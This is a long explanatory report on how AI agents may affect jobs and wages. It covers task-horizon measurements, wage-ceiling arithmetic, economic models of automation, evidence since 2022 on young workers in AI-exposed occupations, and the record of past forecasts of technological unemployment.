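The trend seems more reliable than the exact horizon lengths. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated the analysis while allowing for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

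Multiplying task length by the same factor does not always raise difficulty by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks. Above about half an hour, difficulty rises more evenly with each doubling of task length, so recent gains are easier to compare.

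Horizons are much shorter when measured on everyday work inside AI companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) used data that OpenAI and Google had published about their staff's use of AI. At a success rate of 80 percent, the horizon was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, according to Faisal. Estimates based on METR's tests were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of this gap could arise because employees give agents vague or impossible tasks, which a test would leave out. But real jobs include many vague tasks, so job forecasts need to account for how well agents handle them.

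Agents also do worse when their answers can't be checked automatically. Faisal describes a METR task in which models designed tests for possible use in METR's research. METR's staff judged none of the tests good enough to use, but they rated one recent model's work "borderline above the bar". A year earlier, every model had been clearly below it.

Unlike looms, AI agents help build their successors. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) quotes METR's estimate that the AI developer Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it did historically, with AI responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the speed-up. METR would not be surprised if the pace were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one. Outsiders cannot properly check the estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative from METR's report, *Independent Assessment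 of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

### What slows agents down?

A capable agent may still cost a firm more than a person once the firm accounts for risk. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) models a firm that adds the risks of unreliable work, regulatory violations and reputational damage to the price of an agent. The firm also counts the risks of employing people, who make mistakes, miss work and quit, and then compares the two totals. The model contains no data on how large these risks are.

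Small errors accumulate over a long task. An agent that gets each step right 95 percent of the time will complete 20 steps without a mistake only

0.95^20 ≈ 36 percent

of the time, unless it notices its errors and corrects them. Somebody therefore has to review the result. A computer can test a piece of software in seconds, but a person who reviews a legal strategy may need nearly as long as the lawyer who would have written it.

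Liability can preserve a job even when the agent makes no mistakes. If the law requires a licensed engineer to approve a design, the firm still needs an engineer. The firm also has to give the agent access to its records and write down procedures that staff know by habit. Similar changes helped delay automatic switching at AT&T for decades, although most firms have far fewer connections to rearrange.

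Physical work requires a robot as well as an agent, and someone has to build each robot. Adding a robot roofer would therefore be closer to building another power loom than to starting another software agent. Physical work can also require more computing than people would guess. Korinek and Suh point out in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) that a machine needs very little computation to add numbers in a spreadsheet but a great deal to walk over uneven ground.

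Finally, computing power may not keep getting cheaper at its old pace. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, a reply to a paper on AI and wages, report that microprocessor performance per dollar improved by 48 percent a year from 1994 to 2004 but only 8 percent a year from 2008 to 2013. Better algorithms have more than made up for this slowdown so far. Between 2014 and 2023, they improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in computing power would have, while more efficient hardware contributed a factor of 45.

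Thompson and colleagues also cite an analysis of computer vision, which found that people would remain cheaper at some tasks for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. That result may not apply to general-purpose agents, because a developer can spread the cost of training an agent over millions of customers, while a vision system built for one factory has to recover its cost there.

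### The wage ceiling

The cost of running an agent and checking its work limits what a person can earn for work the agent can also do. Suppose a worker earns $60 an hour. An agent uses $4 of compute to do an hour's worth of her work, and a person then spends six minutes checking and correcting it. If the reviewer also earns $60 an hour, the review costs $6, which brings the total to $10. The firm saves $50 for every hour of human work it replaces.

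A worker who offered to do the job for $10 would match the agent. But if the reviewers belong to the same trade, their pay falls too, and the agent becomes cheaper still. When everyone earns $10, the review costs $1 and the agent costs $5. When everyone earns $5, the agent costs $4.50. The two costs finally meet at the wage w for which

w = 4 + 0.1w, so w = 4 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 4.44 dollars.

In general, if replacing an hour of human work takes c dollars of compute and a share v of an hour for review, the ceiling is

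c ÷ (1 − v).

In Esposito and Zhang's model of AI and new firms, a producer follows the same rule and gives a task to AI when compute and review together cost less than the wage. A firm that expects the agent's mistakes to cost more than a person's can add the difference to c. An extra $5 an hour would raise the ceiling in the example from $4.44 to $10.

Review matters more as it takes up more of the time:

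| Compute per hour replaced | Review takes 10% of the time | Review takes 50% | Review takes 90% |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| $4 | $4.44 | $8 | $40 |
| $20 | $22.22 | $40 | $200 |
| $54 | $60 | $108 | $540 |

If the ceiling is higher than the worker's current wage, the agent does not threaten her yet. If it is as low as $4.44, she will probably lose the job rather than take a pay cut, because $4.44 is below the US federal minimum wage of $7.25.

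The ceiling applies to people who do the whole task themselves. Reviewers do something the agent cannot, so they could go on earning $60 if few people were able to review or if demand grew enough. Ten reviewers can now handle the output of a hundred workers, so buyers would have to want ten times as much to keep everybody employed. If labor was the whole price, the price has fallen from $60 to $10, and the elasticity of demand would have to be

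ln 10 ÷ ln 6 ≈ 1.29.

Demand for some kinds of software may respond that strongly, but demand for tax returns almost certainly does not, because people have no use for extra ones. If agents learn to review each other's work reliably, v falls to zero and human reviewers lose their protection as well.

### Scarce compute and comparative advantage

A firm that saves $50 an hour on each agent will want more agents, and so will its competitors. If there are too few computers, these firms will bid up the price of compute. Once the price has risen 13.5-fold, from $4 to $54 for each hour of work replaced, the ceiling is back at $60 and an agent costs as much as the worker. This protection lasts only while compute is scarce. If the price of compute then halved every year, it would be back to $4 in less than four years.

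The economist Noah Smith argued in 2024 that scarce compute could keep people in well-paid work even if AI became better at everything. He relied on comparative advantage, which David Ricardo used in 1817 to explain why two countries can both gain from trade even when one is more productive in every industry. Each should specialize in the goods it can produce while giving up the least of other goods.

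Suppose that in an hour an agent can write 10 reports or answer 20 letters, while a person can write one report or answer 10 letters. The agent is better at both, but it gives up half a report for every letter it answers, compared with a tenth of a report for the person. If compute is scarce and a report sells for $40, an hour of the agent's time is worth $400. Nobody would use the agent to answer letters for less than $20 each, so a person could charge almost that much and earn nearly $200 an hour.

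Now suppose developers build data centers until an hour of the agent's time costs only $4. The agent can then answer letters for 20 cents each, and a person can earn at most $2 an hour. People still have a comparative advantage in letters, because both they and the agent are as good at each task as before. Comparative advantage therefore guarantees people some work if wages can fall freely, but it doesn't guarantee that the work will pay for food and rent. Data centers could also raise the cost of living by competing with households for land and electricity.

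### Hanson's copied minds

The economist Robin Hanson has argued since the 1990s that cheap copying would drive wages down to the cost of running a copy. In *The Age of Em* (2016), he imagines computer emulations, or ems, of particular people's brains, detailed enough to behave as those people would. Whenever an em can earn more than its hardware, energy and cooling cost, somebody has a reason to make another. The number of workers grows until pay barely covers the cost of running them.

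Hanson compares this with Thomas Malthus's theory that population growth would always bring wages back to subsistence. Something similar happened in hand-loom weaving, where high pay attracted newcomers until the premium disappeared. But a new weaver had to grow up and learn to weave, while a firm could make a new em as soon as it had the hardware.

In Hanson's scenario, most ems are copies of a few hundred exceptionally productive people, and ordinary humans can no longer earn a living by working. Humans who own shares or land could become rich because the em economy would grow very quickly. Those who own nothing would depend on insurance, charity or the state.

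The argument also applies to AI agents, which need not be copies of any person. Agents aren't paid, but their owners rent them out, and competition among owners would push the rental price toward the cost of running an agent. If one company had the only good agent, it could charge almost as much as a human worker costs.

AI might raise wages at first. In an earlier model of Hanson's, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), better machines do this by making the remaining human tasks more valuable. Wages fall later, when machines can do most jobs.

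### Do human tasks run out?

Korinek and Suh treat Hanson's assumption as an open question. They break work into elementary tasks and rank these by how much computing a machine needs to do them. As computing grows, machines can do harder tasks. If there is a hardest task, machines eventually reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Korinek and Suh define as AI that can do every task people can do. Otherwise, some work always remains for people. The human brain has a finite capacity to compute, which is a reason to think that there is a hardest task.

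Korinek and Suh treat a new job as a new combination of old elementary tasks, so the new job titles of the last century do not settle the matter. Writing instructions for an AI model, for example, combines deciding what one wants, writing it down, reading the result and judging it, all of which people did long before the job existed.

Wages can collapse before machines are able to do everything. In the model, capital (which includes computers) does the automated tasks and people do the rest. While machines can do only some tasks, people are scarce and earn more than the machines that could replace them elsewhere. As automation advances, the same capital has to cover more tasks and people crowd into fewer. They stop being scarce when the share of tasks that machines can do reaches

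k ÷ (1 + k),

where k is the amount of capital per worker, in units that do as much work as one person. With ten units per worker, this happens at about 91 percent. In one example with that much capital and tasks that are poor substitutes for each other, wages climb to almost seven times their starting level by the time machines can do about 82 percent of tasks. They then fall by about 85 percent before automation reaches 91 percent. A forecaster who looked at wages when machines could do 80 percent of tasks would have seen nothing but growth.

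Saving and investment can prevent or reverse the fall in wages, because more capital makes labor scarce again. Korinek and Suh therefore describe a race between automation and capital growth and simulate four versions of it.

| Scenario | What machines can do | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | A constant share of the remaining tasks each period, with harder ones always left | Rise forever |
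| Baseline AGI | Everything after 20 years | Collapse as full automation approaches |
| Aggressive AGI | Everything after 5 years | Collapse sooner |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks very soon, with a long tail of harder ones left | Collapse, then recover as capital catches up |

The 5- and 20-year figures come from a guess that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton made in 2023, so the simulations are not evidence about dates. They are more useful for the fourth scenario, where they imply that a sudden advance could reduce wages for years even if people keep some tasks forever. A worker near the end of her career might never see the recovery.

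### When compute sets the wage

Restrepo, a Yale economist who sits on an advisory council at Anthropic, assumes in *We Won't be Missed* (2025) that AI can do all valuable work with enough compute, and that compute keeps growing. The paper distinguishes bottleneck work (such as producing energy or advancing science), which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work (such as hospitality or crafts), which need not.

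Machines eventually do at least part of every kind of bottleneck work. If only people produced energy, for example, its supply would stop growing while computers produced more and more of everything else. It would then be worth moving some of the computers to energy production. Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage therefore doesn't imply that any essential industry will be left to people. People may keep some supplementary work, but only because automating it isn't worth the compute.

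A worker's pay then depends on the compute she saves. If a machine would need α units of compute to do her work, and each unit could produce output worth A somewhere else, nobody will pay her more than

A × α.

The same wage ceiling applies when no review is needed. People in supplementary work earn less than it would cost to automate that work, because employers would automate it if wages were higher. As compute grows, total output grows with it while wages level off, so labor's share of income falls toward zero.

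How soon this could happen depends on how much compute it takes to do a worker's job. Restrepo cites estimates that a brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations a second and that the world's computers could perform about 10^21. By those figures, the world's computers would match 100,000 brains at most. But the estimate of computing capacity dates from 2023, and an AI model may need far less computing than a brain to do the same job. Li and Bye's estimate of tens to hundreds of millions of agents implies that competition would come much sooner.

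Restrepo is more hopeful than Hanson about total wages. He imagines a group of workers who set up a zone without AGI and produce what they did before. They would leave the AI economy if they could earn more in the zone, so total wages in the AI economy cannot be lower than they were before AGI. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, suggest reading Restrepo's paper as a formal version of the argument that even a far superior AI could gain from trading with people.

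The result concerns the sum of all wages, so many workers could still lose. It also requires that people and compute be the only scarce resources. A zone without AI would have to outbid the AI economy for land, energy and materials. If such resources ran short, each extra computer would add less output than the last. Compute would become cheaper, and human pay would fall with it, as Hanson expects. Thompson and colleagues add that Restrepo compares full automation with no automation. Workers today already benefit from partial automation, so full automation could leave them worse off even if his result is correct.

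If a shortage of compute limits how fast firms can automate, they do so gradually and pay changes smoothly. If compute is plentiful and firms are waiting for a better model, pay can drop suddenly when that model arrives. Until then, people whose work AI cannot do may earn unusually high wages, as hand-loom weavers did after machines had made yarn cheap. Their high pay could be a sign that their work is the next bottleneck developers will try to remove.

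### What could keep pay up?

Thompson and colleagues doubt that compute can replace people in work that customers value because a person does it. Audiences watch athletes partly for the human effort, so a faster robot would not be a substitute. As people get richer, they spend more of their income on health care, education, entertainment and similar services, where many may prefer a human. Korinek and Suh find that enough "nostalgic jobs", such as priests and judges, could keep wages growing even after machines could do everything.

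Restrepo argues that customers may give up even a strong preference for human work if a machine's work is sufficiently better. Few parents would refuse a much better diagnosis for a sick child just because it came from a machine. His argument is stronger for medicine than for sport, where customers pay to see what people can do.

There would also have to be enough of these jobs. If millions of displaced office workers became nurses, teachers or performers, competition could push down pay, as it did when newcomers crowded into weaving. Licensing rules might protect those already in a profession, but only by keeping others out.

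Other bottlenecks may not help workers at all, because a bottleneck raises pay only when labor is what's scarce. If growth depends on a scarce mineral, the mineral's owner collects the extra income. Korinek and Suh find that fixed resources of this kind make the outlook for wages worse.

These economists make different assumptions about whether compute can replace people in all the work that a growing economy needs more of. Hanson and Restrepo assume it can. Korinek and Suh work out what follows either way, and Thompson and colleagues think some work will always need a human. Smith's argument can hold even if compute can do all of this work, but only if compute remains scarce enough to be worth more in other uses.

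METR's results cannot settle this, because they mostly concern software and give little evidence of what customers would pay for a human. More informative evidence would show whether firms are cutting the hours they spend on review, and whether human services keep their price when a good AI substitute costs almost nothing.

### Are workers like horses?

Economists have compared workers with horses since at least the early 1980s, when Wassily Leontief did so. Gregory Clark's *A Farewell to Alms* (2007) reports that Britain had about 3.25 million working horses in 1901 and fewer than 2 million in 1924. Railways and steam engines had already taken over much of the heavy work, but the number of horses had kept growing, partly because horses still hauled goods to and from the station. Then motor vehicles took over the short trips too. Clark observes that there was always some wage at which the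 horses could have kept their jobs, but it no longer covered the cost of their feed.

The most a horse's work could earn had fallen below the cost of keeping the horse. Employment of horses had also grown for decades alongside machines, until machines could do the tasks that were left. Two centuries of growth in human jobs alongside machines therefore doesn't guarantee that the growth will continue.

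We can infer little from the history of horses about how close people are to being replaced. Most working horses pulled or carried things, so an engine had to do only a few tasks to replace them. People do thousands of different tasks and can learn others. Unlike horses, people also have money and may use it to hire other people. Even horses kept some work in racing and riding, where customers wanted a horse.

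Unlike horses, people can own property and vote, so their incomes need not fall as far as their wages. A worker who owns shares in an AI company could end up with a higher income even if her skill became worthless. A worker who owns nothing would depend on other people voting to share the gains. The horse comparison holds only if machines will do nearly everything for less than it costs a person to live. Economists disagree about whether they will, so what happened to horses cannot settle the argument.

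## Do jobs and pay since 2022 follow the earlier patterns?

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, American employers have hired fewer young people into the jobs most exposed to AI, while experienced workers in those jobs have mostly kept their work and pay. This looks more like English bootmaking, where young men stopped entering the trade, than hand-loom weaving, where pay collapsed while the number of weavers was still growing. Economists disagree about how much of the change AI has caused.

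### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most detailed evidence comes from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for American employers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses ADP's records to follow between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers at a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by exposure, an estimate of how much of each occupation's work a language model could speed up.

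Employment at these firms grew by about 6 percent after November 2022, and by about 4 percent even in the most exposed group, so there is no sign of mass displacement. Workers aged 22 to 25 did much worse. Their employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. If it had grown at the same pace everywhere, the exposed groups would have had many more young workers. The shortfall is

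1 − 0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 19 percent.

By the same measure, it was 15 percent in July 2025. About half of the 19 percent is lost jobs, and the rest is growth that the exposed jobs missed. Among workers aged 35 to 49, employment in the two most exposed groups rose by about 10 percent.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used records of conversations with Anthropic's model Claude to see whether people in each occupation mostly handed tasks over to AI or used it to help with their own work. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in handing over tasks. The link weakened with age. In occupations where people mostly used AI to help with their own work, young workers' employment did not fall in the same way, and employment of workers over 40 grew slightly faster.

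Young customer-support workers also fared worse, even though the earlier study of a support assistant found that it helped beginners most. An employer may need fewer beginners once each one solves more problems.

### Fewer hires, not more dismissals

The gap in the payroll data came from differences in hiring rather than in separations, which include both dismissals and resignations. Separations became less common after 2022, and among young workers they fell at least as much in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026) similarly finds that unemployment rose more in exposed occupations because people took longer to find work, not because they lost jobs faster.

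Other countries show parts of the same pattern. *AI and the Job Market* (Lorica 2026) reports that in Canada the gap in job-finding rates between exposed and unexposed work has widened sharply, while separation rates remain similar. In South Korea, most of the fall in youth employment since 2022 came in highly exposed industries, many of which employed more people in their fifties.

A fall in hiring shows up quickly among workers aged 22 to 25 because a quarter of them age out of the group each year. Suppose a firm hires 25 people a year, all aged 22, and nobody resigns, so it has 100 workers aged 22 to 25. If it starts hiring 20 a year, the group shrinks to 80 in four years without any dismissals or any effect on the number of older workers. A shortage of experienced workers could appear when the smaller groups of recruits reach their thirties, long after hiring recovers.

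Jobs exposed to AI more often require a degree, so more of their workers start at 22 or later and depend on employers hiring then. A general slowdown in hiring could therefore look like an effect of AI. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap in jobs that do not require a degree, and among workers aged 18 to 21.

California may be an exception to the pattern of few layoffs. *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) uses unemployment insurance claims to track job losses related to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe the group's research as suggestive evidence of more layoffs among college-educated workers in jobs exposed to AI.

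### Interest rates, over-hiring and education

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Brookings summarizes research by Iscenko and Curto Millet, who found that job postings in occupations exposed to AI were falling faster than other postings before ChatGPT's release. They think higher interest rates explain the timing better than AI does.

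When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates, the estimated gap in young workers' employment growth between the most and least exposed groups only fell from 17.9 to 17.8 percentage points. The gap also kept widening after rates peaked. But their measure of sensitivity uses data from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may miss what the 2022 rate increases did to office jobs.

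Over-hiring during the pandemic is a weaker explanation. Young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations, relative to the least exposed, rose about 13 points above its 2018–2019 level by the middle of 2020. It has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall could be a correction, but they had happened by November 2022, and the other 17 came later. Leaving out technology firms or computer occupations makes little difference.

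Education is harder to rule out. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for the share of college graduates in each occupation, the gap fell from 18 points to 9. In a second sample of firms it fell from 19 points to 6, small enough to be chance. We can't tell from the payroll records which figures better estimate AI's effect. The smaller ones are better if the pandemic damaged students' education, but if AI mainly replaces the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect and the larger ones are better.

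Employment among young workers in these industries also fell relative to other workers' in two earlier recessions. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, used government records from 21 states to compare young workers in exposed industries with older workers and with workers in other industries. By the end of 2025, young workers' relative employment had fallen by about 16 percent. By the same measure, it fell by 15 percent during and after the 2001 recession, and by 18 percent during and after the 2008–2009 recession.

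A gap of this size can therefore appear without generative AI. But in the earlier episodes, older workers in the exposed industries also lost jobs, while this time their employment held steady or grew slightly. An ordinary slump does not explain that difference, though Meng and Chen caution that they cannot determine its cause from their data.

### Do the firms that use AI hire less?

A more direct test compares employers that use AI with those that don't. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) did this in Denmark in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, journalists and software developers, and linked the answers to official records of pay, hours and jobs.

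Employment of young workers in exposed occupations also fell in Denmark, but it fell no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others. Workers who used chatbots had about the same earnings and hours as comparable workers who did not. The estimates are precise enough to rule out average effects larger than 2 percent two years after ChatGPT's release.

The March 2026 version of the study adds evidence that work changed though pay did not. About 17 percent of chatbot users at workplaces with active AI policies had taken on new tasks, such as checking the chatbot's output, compared with 8 percent elsewhere. Most users spent the time they saved on other parts of their job.

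American evidence on this point conflicts with the Danish results. Meng and Chen cite a study by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger that found slower junior hiring at firms that had adopted AI. The study identified those firms from job advertisements asking for AI skills, and Humlum and Vestergaard doubt that such advertisements show who uses a chatbot.

The Danish comparison could miss effects of AI on firms that don't use it. Such a firm may lose customers to one that does, or stop hiring because it expects to adopt AI soon. If both kinds of firm hire less, comparing them would show no effect. The Danish records also end in December 2024, so they cover chatbots but not the much more capable agents that followed.

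### What the data can detect

In October 2026, the Budget Lab at Yale still found no clear sign in its regularly updated analysis that AI was affecting jobs. According to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026), the lab's measures of AI use were unrelated to employment or unemployment, and changes in the mix of occupations did not clearly follow AI's arrival.

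This does not contradict the payroll study. Workers aged 22 to 25 are less than a tenth of the payroll sample, and about 57 percent of them worked in the two most exposed groups in 2022. Even if AI caused the whole 21-point difference in growth, the lost jobs would be at most

0.10 × 0.57 × 0.21 ≈ 1.2 percent

of total employment. A change that small, spread over three and a half years, is easy to miss in national figures.

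Each kind of data has different blind spots.

| Data | Main strength | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| ADP payrolls | Monthly figures for millions of workers by age and occupation | Freelancers, many small and new firms, and bonuses |
| US household surveys | Represent the whole population, including people without jobs | Changes in small groups, such as young workers in one occupation |
| US government employment records | Hires and separations by age, industry and state | Workers' occupations, and whether their employers use AI |
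| Danish surveys and registers | Pay and hours of people known to use or not use AI | Changes after 2024, and effects that spread to firms without AI |
| Unemployment claims | Recent layoffs | Jobs that employers never opened, and graduates who never got one |

The payroll results may also overstate the national change. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap in young workers' employment growth between the most and least exposed groups was about 13 points in the payroll sample but only 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. For professional, information and financial firms, the gap was nearly the same in both sources, at over 20 points. The results differ for education, health care and public administration, partly because the Census Bureau changed how it weights the survey to account for migration.

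Meng and Chen found a similar problem in the monthly household survey. They estimate young workers' relative loss at about 12 percent when they use national totals, but about 2 percent when they weight every combination of occupation and state equally.

For recent graduates, the answer can depend on the measure. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no unusual rise in their unemployment in the summer of 2026. But *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that among new graduates with the most exposed majors, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13 percent, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. Unemployment figures don't capture the lost earnings of a computer science graduate who takes a job in a shop.

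### Has pay fallen first?

Hand-loom weavers' pay collapsed before their jobs disappeared, but American employees' pay has shown no such collapse. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay between jobs more and less exposed to AI. Among people who stayed with the same employer, pay grew slightly more slowly in exposed jobs, at all ages. Young people's starting pay showed no clear link with exposure.

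Base pay leaves out bonuses, commissions and shares, which employers can cut more easily than salaries. These make up a large part of pay in many exposed jobs, so the records could leave out some losses in pay.

Edlich and Slok (2026) reach the opposite conclusion in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, written for the investment firm Apollo. They estimate that real wage growth fell by 6.7 percent in occupations with high AI use, with no detectable effect on employment. They found the largest declines among service workers and no significant effect among top earners. Low-paid workers' wages had risen unusually fast after the pandemic, so a return to normal could explain part of the slowdown. Their data are also annual averages for whole occupations, which cannot track individual workers the way payroll records can.

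Freelancers fit the weavers' pattern better. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study of an online labor platform where, four months after ChatGPT's release, writing jobs had fallen by 2 percent and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2 percent. Writers therefore earned about 3 percent less per job. A freelancer agrees on a new price for each job, as a weaver did for each piece of cloth, so the price can fall quickly.

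### Call centers and local losses

Employers everywhere can buy the same AI software on the same day, whereas dial telephones arrived town by town. In the payroll data, young workers' employment in the jobs most exposed to AI fell in every region, by about 21 percent in the West, 13 percent in the Northeast, 9 percent in the Midwest and 7 percent in the South. The decline was largest in the states that use Claude most. So far, though, the losses vary more by occupation and age than by region or state.

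Differences between countries are larger for call centers. Lorica reports that call-center employment is well below its historical trend in several countries. He warns against blaming AI alone for weak employment, because higher interest rates, remote work and the return to normal after the pandemic affected jobs over the same period.

The number of customer service representatives in the United States fell 3.7 percent, from 2,859,000 in 2023 to 2,753,000, according to government figures quoted by Contact Center Pipeline (2026), a trade magazine. The magazine estimates that 30 to 45 percent of call-center workers leave each year. At that rate, employers could make the whole cut by not replacing about four to six weeks' worth of departing workers.

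In the Philippines, by contrast, call-center employment nearly doubled between 2016 and 2025, to 2 million, according to Outsource Accelerator's *AI boom is growing offshore call centers, not shrinking them*. It grew by an average of almost 8 percent a year, while large American companies were cutting thousands of support jobs at home. The nine-year average does not show whether growth slowed after ChatGPT's release.

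AI may even have contributed to that growth. The economist Emma Harrington told Fortune (2026) that companies can hire across borders more easily when software reduces language barriers. A call center in Ohio could then lose work to one in Manila, where AI helps the workers. The Manila jobs would be at risk later if AI agents learned to handle the calls alone. Bank tellers similarly gained from cash machines and then lost work to banking apps.

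### Why the bootmakers are the closer comparison

Today's office workers have fared differently from the weavers largely because people enter the work differently. Newcomers could crowd into weaving without permission, but a junior accountant cannot start until a firm hires her. When firms need fewer accountants, they usually leave vacancies empty before they cut the salaries of people they want to keep, so fewer people enter the occupation while existing employees' pay holds up.

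Artisan bootmaking also shrank mainly because fewer people entered the trade, but the census did not record bootmakers' pay, so the comparison with today has evidence only on employment. The bootmakers had sixty years to adjust, while the data on generative AI cover less than four. Many of today's entrants have already paid for a degree, whereas a bootmaker's son could choose another trade before he started training.

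The comparison also applies only to employees. Freelance writers and translators compete in a market as open to newcomers as weaving was, so a forecaster should expect their pay to fall sooner.

### What would show that the pattern is changing?

The clearest warning would be a rise in separations among experienced workers in exposed jobs, relative to workers of the same age in less exposed jobs. The comparison matters because a recession would raise layoffs in both groups. According to Lorica, companies that adopt AI still report few direct layoffs and are much more likely to retrain their staff. Monthly payroll figures and California's unemployment claims should show a change earlier than annual surveys.

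Falling pay would be another warning, but average pay can hide it. Suppose a firm employs ten seniors at $100,000 and ten juniors at $60,000, for an average of $80,000. If it cuts the juniors to five, the average rises to about $86,700, although nobody has had a raise. Starting pay for similar recruits is a better early measure, as is total pay, including bonuses, for people who stay in the same job.

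The most important change would be job losses among workers of all ages where AI agents work without human help, because the current figures mostly describe people working alongside AI. Lorica reports that in the median occupation where researchers have observed AI use, AI is used for about 21 percent of tasks, and that it is used for more than three-quarters of tasks in only about 3 percent of occupations. Call centers are a good place to look for such losses, since an AI agent can sometimes handle a whole conversation and the employer can count how many customers still ask for a person.

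There are some signs of a wider effect. *There Are Now Growing Signs That AI Is Hurting Employment* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a Financial Times article about a Goldman Sachs analysis that linked AI exposure with higher unemployment in professional industries outside technology, such as finance. The newspaper added many caveats, and the analysis does not show whether experienced workers were losing jobs or new workers were failing to get them.

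## How good have forecasts of technological unemployment been?

The best-known forecasts of mass unemployment caused by machines have either failed or set no date to check them against. They were more often wrong about what employers and customers would do with the machines than about the machines themselves. In recent years, by contrast, most forecasters have underestimated AI progress but correctly expected employment to hold up so far.

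A forecast about AI and jobs combines three others: capability (what AI can do), adoption (how much employers use it) and employment (how many jobs remain as a result). Suppose a forecaster sees an 80 percent chance that agents will be able to do a certain job by 2030. If they can, she sees a 50 percent chance that most employers will use them for it by then, and if employers do, a 40 percent chance that the occupation loses half its jobs. The chance of losing half the jobs this way is

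0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 16 percent,

even though she is fairly confident about capability.

| Forecast | What it said | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Ricardo, 1821 | Machines can harm workers as a class | None | Many hand workers lost badly, but total employment grew |
| John Maynard Keynes, 1930 | Temporary unemployment, then a 15-hour week | 2030 | Right about income, far off on hours |
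| *The Triple Revolution*, 1964 | Computers would leave too few jobs to go round | None | US unemployment fell to 3.5% by 1969 |
| US automation commission, 1966 | Technology would not cause mass unemployment in the next decade | About 1975 | Right about technology |
| Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, 2013 | 47% of US jobs at high risk of becoming automatable | "Perhaps a decade or two" | Made no forecast of job losses |
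| Geoffrey Hinton, 2016 | Stop training radiologists | 2021, or perhaps 2026 | Demand for radiologists grew |
| Dario Amodei, 2025 | AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% | May 2030 | Open, with unemployment at 4.2% in June 2026 |

### Ricardo and Keynes

In 1821 Ricardo added a chapter to his *Principles of Political Economy* to withdraw his earlier opinion that machines benefited every class. In his example, a capitalist spends £13,000 a year on workers, who produce goods worth £15,000. He consumes the £2,000 profit. One year he has half of the workers build a machine worth £7,500 while the others produce £7,500 of goods. After taking his usual £2,000, he has only £5,500 for wages the next year, so he can employ about 42 percent as many people as before, though the machine can still earn him the same profit.

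Ricardo's example shows that an invention can be profitable for its owner and still harm workers. Hand-loom weavers were losing most of their pay at the time, but for a different reason. They lost it to competition from newcomers and then from cheap machine-made cloth, while Ricardo's workers lose because the capitalist has put the money for their wages into a machine. Ricardo didn't say how likely this was, and he thought that inventions usually arrived gradually and that higher profits could lead to new hiring.

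Keynes wrote in 1930 that people were finding ways to save labor faster than they were finding new uses for it. He called the resulting unemployment "a temporary phase of maladjustment". He expected that within a hundred years, living standards in the leading economies would be four to eight times higher and people would work perhaps 15 hours a week. American output per person is already within his range, but private-sector employees still average about 34 hours a week because people mostly chose to buy more rather than work less.

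### The automation scare of the 1960s

In March 1964 a group that included the chemist Linus Pauling sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum called *The Triple Revolution*. It argued that computers and automatic machines could soon produce almost unlimited output with little human help, and it proposed a guaranteed income. Unemployment had been above 5 percent every year since 1958, which made the argument believable.

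Congress set up a commission on automation, which reported in 1966 that output per hour was growing by about 3 percent a year, up from 2 percent before the war. The commission found this change too small to explain unemployment at the time and blamed weak demand, which the government could raise by cutting taxes or spending more. The next few years supported this diagnosis. After a tax cut and a rise in military spending, unemployment fell to 3.5 percent by 1969, while computers continued to spread. It reached 8.5 percent in 1975, but that followed an oil shock and a recession, and productivity growth had slowed by then.

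The memorandum's first error was to overestimate computers, which in 1964 could do little that a programmer had not spelled out. The commission did accept that technology would keep eliminating particular jobs, and it recommended public jobs for people who could not find work.

### What the 47 percent meant

Frey and Osborne had machine-learning researchers label 70 occupations as automatable or not. They then trained a statistical model to extend those judgments to 702 occupations, using measures such as the dexterity, originality and persuasion each one required. They estimated that 47 percent of American employment was in occupations with more than a 70 percent chance of being automatable. They wrote that they were not estimating how many jobs would disappear.

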